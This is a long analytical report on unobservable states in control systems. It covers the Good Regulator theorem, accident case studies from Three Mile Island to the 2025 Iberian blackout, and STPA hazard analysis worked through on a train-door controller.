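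Finally, a controller could choose at random. Every command is unsafe in at least one of the two states, so the probabilities of an unsafe command in x and in y add up to at least 1. Randomising can reduce the larger of these probabilities from 1 to one half at best, and it does so by increasing the other.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar limit for agents that bet on what will happen next. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two histories, but one outcome has a 90 per cent chance after the first and a 10 per cent chance after the second. If the agent meets both histories equally often, it will win half its bets whatever its betting strategy. An agent that could tell the histories apart would win 90 per cent.

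If the controller knows the probability of each state, randomising cannot reduce its average loss below that of the best single command. Randomising can help when the controller does not know the probabilities, or when an opponent who can predict its choice picks the state. But people working with a randomising controller cannot predict what it will do, and it may fail a test that it passed before.

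### Whether a controller needs a model

The proof does not require the controller to have a process model, but STAMP assumes one, following Ashby's condition that a controller must have or be a model of the process. The best-known argument for this condition is a theorem that Ashby published with the engineer Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They hoped to change model-making "from optional to compulsory".

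In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system produces an event s, the regulator (their word for a controller) responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these regulators always gives the same response to the same event. They call the regulator a model of the system because a fixed mapping turns the system's events into the regulator's responses.

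To prove this, suppose one of the best regulators sometimes responds to s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not one of the best. All its responses to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the designer can keep just one of these responses.

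Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator could be just as successful without being a model. The title of their paper therefore overstates the theorem, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem's notion of a model is very weak, since a device that copied its input to its output would qualify. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, because a thermostat that reliably heated a living room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score very well.

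Wentworth's other main objection, which matters more for unobservable states, is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, s. This amounts to assuming that the regulator knows the state perfectly, so the theorem cannot show what a controller needs when part of the state is hidden.

In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Richard Kennaway argues that the theorem does not cover ordinary feedback control, because a room thermostat senses the temperature it controls and not the weather that disturbs it. The explainer's author replies that one can treat the loop as a chain of separate time steps. Kennaway rejects this and points to precision temperature controllers that sense only the temperature and whose manuals show no sign of a model.

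Conant and Ashby used the example of a cow to compare regulators that respond to an error with those that respond to its cause. A cow's brain responds when its blood cools, but its skin can detect cold air before that happens. The two held that their theorem applied to both kinds of regulator, but that one that waits for an error can never remove all variation.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes a more rigorous result from control theory, the internal model principle. Under certain conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Many simple controllers add up their past errors and adjust their output by the total. This total can hold steady at whatever value cancels a constant disturbance, so it counts as a model of that disturbance. Kennaway's temperature controllers may therefore contain a model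 in this sense, even though they contain no description of the room or the weather.

Wentworth gives conditions under which the best regulator must keep a model in a much stronger sense. Under these conditions, the regulator receives information in at least two stages and stores only what it needs from the first. Later information can change the task, so any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system could affect the right decision. The regulator's memory must then be equivalent to the full set of probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for agents that perform well on average but not perfectly, but notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

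Virgo and colleagues take a different approach and prove a version that covers every good regulator, where "good" means that the regulator and its surroundings can stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer lists the states its surroundings might be in. The observer can treat this list as the regulator's belief, and the list changes consistently as new sensor readings arrive. Regulation succeeds if every state on the list is acceptable.

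Because the theorem covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without sensing anything, and the theorem assigns it a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this interpretation is not worth taking seriously. The overflow pipe is a similar case, since it limits the level without recording it.

A controller therefore needs a process model in the ordinary sense only when the right command depends on something its present reading does not show. Unobservable states are dangerous in that same situation, so STAMP's emphasis on process models is reasonable even though the 1970 theorem does not justify it.

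### Perfect feedback and a wrong model

A controller can have accurate feedback about the present state and still predict the next state incorrectly. Suppose the tank has a new gauge that always shows the exact level. The controller closes the feed valve at 9.9 metres, assuming that the flow will stop at once. But the pipe beyond the valve still holds enough liquid to raise the level by 0.2 metres, so the level reaches 10.1 metres. The error was in the controller's rule for how the process responds to a command.

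The framework of Virgo and colleagues allows for this kind of error, because the environment an agent "believes" it is in can differ from its actual environment. A more accurate gauge would not help the tank's controller. The controller could correct its rule by comparing the predicted level with the resulting level. But unless somebody had first tested the valve at a lower level, it could do this only after the tank had exceeded the limit once.

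A wrong model can also go unnoticed for a long time because it produces the right commands. A controller that puts the chance of an overfull tank at 1 in 10 will stop the feed, and so will one that puts it at 1 in 1,000, so an observer could not tell from the commands which estimate was more accurate. If a needless stop cost 100 instead of 1, the threshold for stopping would rise to about 1 in 100, and only the first controller would stop the feed. Nayebi proves a general version of this for bets. The best choices at even odds may not reveal the probabilities behind them, but the best choices on the same bet at many different odds do.

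## Accidents in which controllers could not see the state

Investigators of accidents on Earth usually have recordings and witnesses, unlike the board that studied the loss of Mars Polar Lander. They can therefore check what a controller could have known and ask whether the relevant state was unobservable, unmeasured but inferable, or misread by an instrument or a person.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

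At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to limit the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

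The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that a lamp on the control room operators' panel went out when the electrical signal to open the relief valve ended. The lamp showed the command, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve had closed. The plant's owner had installed the lamp after the valve failed open in an incident a year earlier.

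The operators also had no instrument for the water level in the core. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit. A high level there normally means that the reactor is full. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the tank, so the reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

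Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so within minutes they shut off one pump and throttled the other. Cutting the flow was the unsafe control action. It would have been reasonable if the reactor had been full of water and the valve closed, but here it helped to uncover the fuel, and about half the core melted.

Neither state was strictly unobservable. The pipe beyond the valve was hot enough to suggest a leak, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an earlier, smaller leak. Gauges on the tank that collected the escaping water also showed signs of trouble, but they were on a panel behind the main one. The reactor's pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, a combination that the operators' training had not covered. More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident.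 Later, sensors above the core became very hot, but the computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700 degrees Fahrenheit.

The leak ended when the crew closed a backup valve on the same pipe. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. If so, someone who had just arrived could suspect the open valve from the same instruments. The valve position and the water level were not measured, but at least a crew with better training and fewer alarms could have inferred them.

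### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot (52-metre) tower for separating hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. It overflowed, liquid and vapour shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting cloud exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

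The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents in the United States, found in its 2007 final report that the tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. At about 1 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the transmitter showed 7.9 feet and falling slowly.

The reading fell because the transmitter measured the buoyancy of a cylinder hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covered the cylinder, adding more made no difference, but as the tower heated up, the liquid became less dense and supported the cylinder less. The gauge showed a believable level returning towards normal, whereas one stuck at its maximum might have made the operators suspicious. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to use.

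The unsafe control action was to keep feeding the tower with its outlet closed. The transmitter misread the level, and its reading alone was practically useless for distinguishing ten feet from 158 feet. But the operators could have inferred the level from other information. They knew roughly where it had started, and the control system measured the flows in and out. Adding up those flows would have shown that the tower held far too much liquid. The display made this harder by putting the two flows on different screens and not calculating a balance.

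BP's investigators gave more weight to the operators' actions. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report named personnel's failure to follow established procedures as one of the critical factors. The procedures required the operators to draw liquid off, and doing so would probably have prevented the overflow. But the transmitter, not the breach of procedure, explains why experienced people saw nothing wrong for three hours.

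### Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987

The British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. As it gathered speed, water poured onto the car deck, and it capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The official inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, found that the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer responsible for checking the doors had seen a man he took to be that crewman and left for the bridge, where he was also required before sailing.

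The controller, the ship's master, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator to show whether they were shut. The company's standing orders required officers to report any problem and instructed the master to assume the ship was ready for sea if he heard nothing. He would therefore have heard nothing if the doors were shut and the ship could safely sail, but also if nobody had checked them, in which case ordering the ship to sail was fatal.

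The master could not tell from the information that reached the bridge whether the doors were open or closed. This was a result of the company's rules and equipment, because the door position was easy to measure. A switch on each door connected to a lamp on the bridge would have shown it, and so would a rule that the ship could not leave until somebody reported the doors closed. Even without either, the master could have found out with one call.

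The captain of a sister ship had requested such lamps in 1985. One manager asked in reply whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the crewman was "awake and sober". After the accident, the company fitted lamps to its other ships within days.

### The collision near Washington, January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was descending towards runway 33 on an approach path which crossed the helicopter route.

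The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the altitude of the collision as 278 feet. The helicopter's barometric altimeters, which calculate altitude from air pressure, probably showed about 100 feet less, in which case the crew would have believed they were below the maximum permitted altitude.

This could happen without a faulty altimeter. Investigators found similar errors in test flights of other helicopters from the same unit. The Army attributed 20 to 45 feet of the error in those flights to the instrument, 50 feet to the airflow around a helicopter carrying external fuel tanks, and 36 feet to the air temperature. Each error was allowable, and together they could explain the difference. Routine ground checks could not reveal the airflow error because the rotor was not turning.

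The crew misread their altitude, but the correct height was available on the same instrument panel and could have corrected the error. Each pilot had a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the surface with radio waves. Over the river, this distance was practically the same as height above sea level. But most of the twelve pilots investigators interviewed from the unit said they used the barometric altimeter to stay under the maximum altitude.

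The route was unsafe even with a correct altitude reading. Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying at exactly 200 feet over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. Army and airline pilots have to hold their altitude only to within 100 feet.

The other important state was which aeroplane the helicopter crew were watching. About two minutes before the collision, the tower controller told them about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the crew responsible for avoiding the other aircraft by eye, and the controller approved. The NTSB thinks the instructor probably picked the wrong aeroplane, since several were approaching and looked like points of light through night vision goggles.

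"Traffic in sight" sounded the same to the tower controller whether the pilot was looking at the right aeroplane or the wrong one, so the controller could not detect the crew's mistake from the reply alone. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes gave this reply before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. The crew also missed parts of the controller's messages. Interference removed the word "circling", which would have hinted at the jet's unusual path, and a crew member pressing a microphone button blocked the later instruction to "pass behind that" aircraft. The tower had no equipment to show when a transmission was blocked.

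The tower controller's radar display showed the two aircraft converging, so he did not need to know what the crew were looking at. A conflict alert appeared 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but he did not order either aircraft to turn or climb. According to Homendy, a standard safety alert to either crew, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction, could have prevented the collision.

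The alert on his display sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were flying apart, and it was audible in the background of 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour. According to research cited by the board, an estimated 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance. He was also handling up to twelve aircraft, doing work that two people could have shared. The danger was observable to him, but he had little time and attention to recognise it.

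He also could not use his display to check the helicopter's altitude independently, because the transponder sent the radar the reading from the right-hand barometric altimeter, rounded to 100-foot increments.

The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, a signal that broadcasts an aircraft's position. The NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal. However, in a simulation, a system that received such traffic data would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the system they had.

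The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first in its probable cause the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which placed the helicopter route close to the approach path and did not act on warnings about it. The report also lists the altimeter errors and the crew's failure to see the jet as causes.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

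On 28 April 2025 the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* calls the collapse the largest European grid incident in over two decades. The article reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, and that restoring Spain's supply took 16 hours.

The controllers were the grid operators, and the most important state was the voltage across the network. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage is too high. If a generator that disconnects has been helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid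 reductions in output and the disconnection of generators.

Grid operators had little information about small generators, such as rooftop solar panels. The operators' meters show only net demand, which is consumption minus local generation. Net demand rises by 300 megawatts if households use 300 megawatts more, or if rooftop panels producing 300 megawatts switch off. These changes may need different responses, but operators cannot distinguish them from the meter readings.

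The panel's preliminary factual report, from October 2025, found that net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 megawatts in just under a minute shortly before the collapse. Even with months to study the measurements, the panel could not tell from them whether small generators had disconnected, consumption had risen, or both.

Readings from the main network could also look normal while small generators were disconnecting. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says that, according to manufacturers' data, high voltage disconnected many small solar installations that day. Such installations are sensitive to local voltage, which can be too high even when the voltage on the main network is acceptable.

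In its final report on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the panel wrote that limited voltage control, protection settings and the behaviour of small generators were "compounded by limited observability", according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain Portugal blackout*. The panel therefore treats poor visibility as something that made other problems worse. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, blamed voltage control, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

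In Ashby's terms, the action condition failed at least as badly as the observability condition. Operators could measure the high voltage on the main network but did not have enough means to lower it in time. Complete data on rooftop solar output would not have changed that during a 90-second cascade, although it might have persuaded operators to keep more voltage control ready that morning.

It is also hard to name one unsafe control action. According to the factual report, operators responded to oscillations earlier that day by changing power flows and connecting more lines. These measures were right for the oscillations and reduced them, but they also raised the voltage. It was still within limits at the time, but there was less margin for a further rise.

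### What managers and regulators could see

Managers and regulators work from summaries, which can hide a dangerous state just as a gauge can. At Texas City, one figure managers watched was the rate of personal injuries. This rate mostly counts accidents such as falls and cuts, so it can be the same at a refinery with a defective tower as at one with a sound tower. The federal workplace safety agency had a similar problem. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the board found that the agency had concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates and had failed to enforce its own rules on hazardous processes at refineries.

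Better figures might not have been enough, because the CSB also blamed cost-cutting, pressure to produce and a failure to invest, which concern the company's goals. For example, a manager who knows an alarm is broken and does not pay to repair it already has adequate feedback.

Before the Washington collision, the Army and the FAA were unaware of the same danger for different reasons. The Army had no programme for collecting flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Investigators later analyzed flight tracks held elsewhere and found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the maximum altitude at some point on the stretch of the route that included the accident site.

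The FAA had many sources of data but did not combine them. One of its automated systems produced 874 reports of potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and tower controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. According to Homendy, helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane an average of 5.6 times a month.

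The FAA's process model was wrong even though some people in the organisation understood the danger. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, tower controllers formed a working group and proposed moving the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the 2025 collision happened. According to the NTSB report, the FAA refused because hotspots are for movements on the ground.

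Three Mile Island had a similar precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators also cut back the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before their accident.

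### Whether a safe command was available

In four of the five accidents, the controller had a command that would have been safe whatever the hidden state was.

| Accident | State that mattered | What the controller could have known | Command that was safe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Valve position and water level in the core | Unmeasured, but inferable from other instruments | Close the backup valve |
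| Texas City | Liquid level in the tower | Misread by the transmitter, but inferable from the flows | Stop the feed |
| Herald of Free Enterprise | Position of the bow doors | Unmeasured, but available by asking | Stay in port until somebody reports the doors closed |
| Washington | Helicopter's altitude, and which aeroplane its crew were watching | Altitude misread; the crew's mistake unobservable from their reply | Hold the helicopter away from the approach path |
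| Iberian blackout | Output of small generators and the voltage near them | Unobservable from measurements on the main network | None obvious once the cascade had begun |

The safe commands all took extra time, and people had reasons to avoid them. Army pilots told the NTSB that the tower had usually held them back when an aeroplane was landing on runway 33. But holding helicopters routinely would have added to congestion at an airport that already had trouble handling its traffic, and visual separation let all the aircraft keep moving. Visual separation had also worked many times before, as had sailing without a report about the doors.

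### The hindsight objection

A missing signal often looks obvious after an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how an event turned out judge that outcome more likely than people who are not told do. They also tend to think they would have predicted it. An investigator who knows that the relief valve was open will notice the readings that pointed to it, but the operators had to pick those readings out of more than a hundred alarms.

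This bias can distort judgements about observability in both directions. Investigators may say that a state was observable because they could work it out from the recordings over several months, when the crew had only seconds. They may also call for a new indicator because it would have shown this particular fault, without considering how many other faults would have seemed to warrant one equally before the accident. Fitting an indicator for each of them would again overwhelm the crew with alarms.

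Asking how often the same signal appeared when nothing was wrong helps guard against hindsight. The hot pipe at Three Mile Island and the conflict alert at Washington were both familiar from normal days, so they were much weaker evidence at the time than they seem now. The radar altimeter is a harder case because its reading was correct throughout, but pilots who had never heard of the 100-foot error had no reason to prefer it.

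Evidence from before an accident is better than evidence gathered afterwards, because the people who produced it did not know the outcome. The request for door lamps in 1985, the warning after Davis-Besse and the proposal to move the helicopter route each predate the relevant accident. The level transmitter at Texas City can be criticised without such a warning, because its range was in its specification and anyone could have compared it with the height of the tower.

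Even early warnings should be treated with some caution, because investigators look for them after they know what happened. The working group in Washington named three hotspots, and the collision took place at one of them. If it had happened elsewhere, the same proposal might have seemed to prove that the tower's controllers were worried about the wrong places. The door lamps are a more convincing example, because a sister ship had already sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because the man who should have closed them was asleep.

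The choice of cases also limits the conclusions, because investigators examine accidents thoroughly but not the ferries that sailed safely for years without door indicators. Five accidents can show how a hidden state contributes to a disaster, but not what share of accidents hidden states cause or how often controllers cope with them successfully. Estimating those rates would require studying ordinary operations too, including the many days when operators guessed the state correctly.

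## Finding unobservable states with hazard analysis

Before the Texas City explosion, anyone could have compared the level transmitter's range with the tower's height, but somebody had to think of doing so. Hazard analysis is an organised search for such problems before they cause an accident. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson and Thomas base on STAMP, has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and look for loss scenarios. A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might not take effect.

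Thomas (2013) demonstrates the method on an automated controller for train doors in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is anything that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Here a person might fall out of the train, be hit by a closing door or be trapped inside during an emergency. Thomas derives three hazards:

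1. The doors close on a person in the doorway.
2. The doors open while the train is moving or is not at a platform.
3. People cannot get out in an emergency.

A hazard is a state of the whole system, so a door sensor failure is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from such causes easily overlook less obvious ones. The list of hazards also limits what the analysis covers. Doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop are a hazard only if the analysts count passenger inconvenience as a loss.

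The second step is to draw the control structure. The door controller can give four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. To work out what feedback a controller needs, Leveson and Thomas start from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller, for example, has to release and reapply the brakes when the wheels skid, so it must detect skidding, and for that it needs the wheel speeds. The door controller's hazards depend on four facts: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether somebody is in the doorway, and whether there is an emergency that requires evacuation.

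Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose missing feedback. A diagram of the Herald of Free Enterprise would have shown the master ordering the ship to sail, with no line running from the bow doors to the bridge.

### The context table

The third step is to find the circumstances in which giving or withholding each command leads to a hazard. Thomas does this with a context table, in which each row is one combination of the facts the controller needs to know. Four facts with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 contexts, but the analyst can merge rows where a fact makes no difference.

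The table below combines Thomas's two tables for the "open" command. The last column is based on a list of unsafe "close" commands in Thomas (2012), an earlier report with the same title for Sandia National Laboratories.

| Context | Train | Emergency | At a platform | Person in doorway | Giving "open" | Withholding "open" | Giving "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stopped | No | Yes | No | Safe | Safe | Safe |
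| B | Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| C | Stopped | No | No | No | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| D | Stopped | No | No | Yes | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| E | Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Safe if prompt | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| F | Moving | No | Either | Either | Unsafe | Safe | Safe if doorway clear |
| G | Moving | Yes | Either | Either | Unsafe | Safe | Safe if doorway clear |

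Two of these rows required a judgement. In context D, a door has caught somebody and the train has stopped away from a platform. Thomas assumes it is best not to open the door, in case the person falls out, and to alert the crew. In context G, opening the doors could injure passengers, and keeping the doors shut could trap them. He suggests giving passengers a way into the neighbouring cars and using the brakes to stop the train.

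Thomas also turns the table into rules that a computer can check. For a given command and context c, let HP(c) mean that giving the command leads to a hazard, HNP(c) that withholding it does, and R(c) that the controller is required to give it. A safe design has to satisfy two conditions in every context:

HP(c) ⇒ not R(c)  
HNP(c) ⇒ R(c)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no design can satisfy both conditions. A program can find all such conflicts, but engineers usually have to change the system to resolve them.

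### Which contexts the controller can distinguish

Thomas's rules treat each context separately, as if the controller knew which one it was in. The check below is this report's addition to the published method. It applies the earlier proof about indistinguishable states to the context table.

If contexts c₁ and c₂ give the controller the same feedback, then R(c₁) = R(c₂). But if withholding the command is hazardous in c₁ and giving it is hazardous in c₂, R(c₁) must be true and R(c₂) must be false. The controller therefore cannot make the safe choice in both contexts, even though each has one.

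The controller must give the "open" command in contexts B and E and withhold it in C, D, F and G, which makes eight pairs to check. In three of them the contexts always differ in at least two facts, so feedback about either fact is enough. The other five pairs can depend on a single fact:

| "Open" is required | "Open" is unsafe | Only difference |
|---|---|---|
| B: person caught in a door at a platform | D: person caught in a door away from a platform | Position |
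| B: person caught in a door at a platform | F: the same, but the train is moving | Motion |
| E: emergency, train stopped away from a platform | C or D: ordinary stop away from a platform | Emergency |
| E: emergency, train stopped | G: emergency, train moving | Motion |

For each row, the analyst asks which sensor reports the difference and whether it could give the same reading in both contexts.

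The controller also has to interpret a missing signal. Thomas suggests that it should assume the train is not at a platform when the position sensor sends nothing. This assumption is right in context D, but in context B it leaves somebody caught in the door. A missing emergency signal is no easier to interpret, because assuming an emergency would open the doors between stations, while assuming normal operation could trap people in a fire.

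The doorway sensor does not appear in the table, because opening the doors at a platform is safe whether or not somebody is standing in the doorway. The sensor matters when the doors have to close. If it fails, the controller can leave the doors open and hold the train at the platform, which only delays the train. A controller can therefore act safely without knowing a value if one command is safe either way. Thomas slightly overstates the problem in his 2012 report when he says that a controller that does not know the values related to hazards cannot be designed to act safely.

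Checking pairs of contexts is enough when the controller either gives or withholds a single command. When it chooses among several commands, analysts have to check larger groups too. They should also compare whole records of feedback, not just the latest readings.

### Bad decisions and inadequate feedback

The fourth step is to look for the causes of unsafe commands. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gave it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or missing from the design, or because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback.

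Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, regroups these causes into four classes by where in the control loop the problem arises. The examples in the right-hand column apply these classes to doors that open on a moving train.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The feedback shows the context correctly, but the controller gives the unsafe command | The speed reading is right, but the program lets an emergency signal override it |
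| 2 | The feedback does not adequately show the context | The speed reading is zero although the train is moving |
| 3 | The controller acts safely, but the process receives the unsafe command anyway | A maintenance panel sends "open" to the same door motor |
| 4 | The process does not receive the unsafe command but behaves as if it had | A worn latch lets the door slide open |

The two cases need different remedies. A better speed sensor would not help in the first case, because the controller already has the right reading. In the second case, reprogramming the controller helps only if it can infer from other information that the train is moving.

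Unobservable states fall into class 2, along with late, conflicting and inaccurate feedback and feedback that overwhelms the controller. For each of these, analysts ask what could cause it if a component failed, and then what could cause it if nothing failed. Thomas uses Mars Polar Lander to show the value of the second question. If the touchdown sensor was working as specified and still signaled a touchdown while the lander was in the air, something other than the ground must have triggered it. This leads the analyst to consider the movement of the legs as they unfolded.

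That accident probably involved classes 1 and 2. The false signal belongs to class 2, while the software's later use of it is closer to class 1. Engineers could have prevented the loss by correcting either problem.

In the thesis, Thomas examines the case where an emergency signal never reaches the door controller. The sensor may have stopped working after years without an emergency, other gases may have overwhelmed it, or it may be the wrong type for the kind of fire. His proposed requirements include testing the sensor at fixed intervals and fitting a manual emergency lever.

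The pair E and G leads to another requirement. Suppose the controller uses a wheel-speed sensor to decide whether the train has stopped. Under hard braking the wheels can lock and slide along the rails, so the sensor reads zero while the train is still moving. Drivers are most likely to brake hard in an emergency, which is when the controller is also most likely to receive a signal to open the doors. A suitable requirement would be:

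*In an emergency, the door controller must not open the doors until a speed measurement that does not depend on wheel rotation also shows that the train has stopped. It must then open them within a specified time.*

A radar pointed at the track could supply the second measurement. The controller could also use recorded wheel speeds, since a fall from 60 kilometres an hour to zero in one second is faster than any train can brake. Under the requirement, however, a broken radar would keep the doors shut in a fire. The manual lever would let people out, but passengers could also pull it while the train is moving. The analysts would have to add the lever to the control structure and repeat the steps.

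### How well STPA finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods. These include fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects criticality analysis, which works forward from the failures of each component. They report that STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an earlier accident that nobody had told the analysts about.

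Such blind tests are valuable because they rule out hindsight. But the handbook gives no designs or numbers for these comparisons. It only cites workshop presentations, and its authors developed the method.

In his thesis, Thomas reports that his procedure revealed safety requirements for spacecraft and air transport that engineers had never considered during normal development. Here too, the developer of a method is judging his own work. He acknowledges that the analysis takes more effort as systems become more complex, and that filling in detailed tables by hand can be slow. Beginners may need even longer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn the process within a few weeks. It recommends that AI companies start with a narrow trial to learn STPA's costs and benefits.

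Thomas's 2012 report describes a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that has no branch for an air traffic controller failing to notice a conflict alert. The tree does include the alert not appearing and the controller mistaking it for a false alarm. The analysts could have added the missing branch, and somebody using STPA could also overlook that cause. However, STPA prompts analysts to examine the feedback behind each unsafe command, while fault tree analysis gives them little guidance on which causes to look for.

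Thomas's thesis gives an example of feedback that a real type of controller does not use. In a nuclear plant, a valve can isolate a steam generator, which normally carries heat away from the reactor. The valve should close if a tube in the generator ruptures or one of two pipes leaks. But closing it also removes a source of cooling, so other systems have to take over. Each of the three breaks can be present or absent, and cooling from the other systems can be adequate or inadequate, so the table has 16 contexts. In seven of them, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that previous safety analyses may not have considered these seven contexts.

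If only the tube has ruptured and the other cooling systems are adequate, the valve should close. If they are inadequate, Thomas and the experts provisionally judged that it may be best to leave the valve open and accept some contamination. Thomas found that existing valve controllers do not use the state of the other cooling systems and may close the valve after any rupture. These controllers cannot distinguish the two contexts, however well they detect the rupture. The example shows that a context table can reveal a gap that earlier analyses may have missed. It does not show that any particular plant is unsafe, because Thomas analyzed a generalized design and asked for specialists to review his assumptions.

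### Limits and replies

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) names complexity and dependence on analysts' judgement as the main limitations of STPA. Even the small door example contains questionable entries. Thomas marks withholding "open" as safe in context G, although passengers then cannot get out in an emergency, which is his third hazard. In another table, he writes that a controller might open the doors of a moving train because it mistakenly believes the train is moving. He presumably meant that it mistakenly believes the train has stopped.

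A reviewer can catch errors like these because the tables show the reasoning row by row. A missing variable is harder to catch, because a table that ignored emergencies would look just as complete. A table that treated doors only as open or closed would also look complete, but Thomas warns that it would overlook doors that are partly open.

In his 2024 tutorial, Thomas reports that the revised fourth step makes results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, though it takes longer to learn. He lists applications over eight years, including work with the US Army, General Motors and Google, and says that each one revealed causes that had been overlooked. He gives no measurements of how closely different analysts agreed. To measure agreement, several teams would need to analyze the same system independently.

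The second limit is that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that proof covers only the ways a command can be wrong, not whether the analysts have listed every hazard, controller or context. Thomas suggests that the formal structure of the revised fourth step could support proofs that a set of scenarios covers every case. Such a proof would still apply only to the system as the analysts modelled it.

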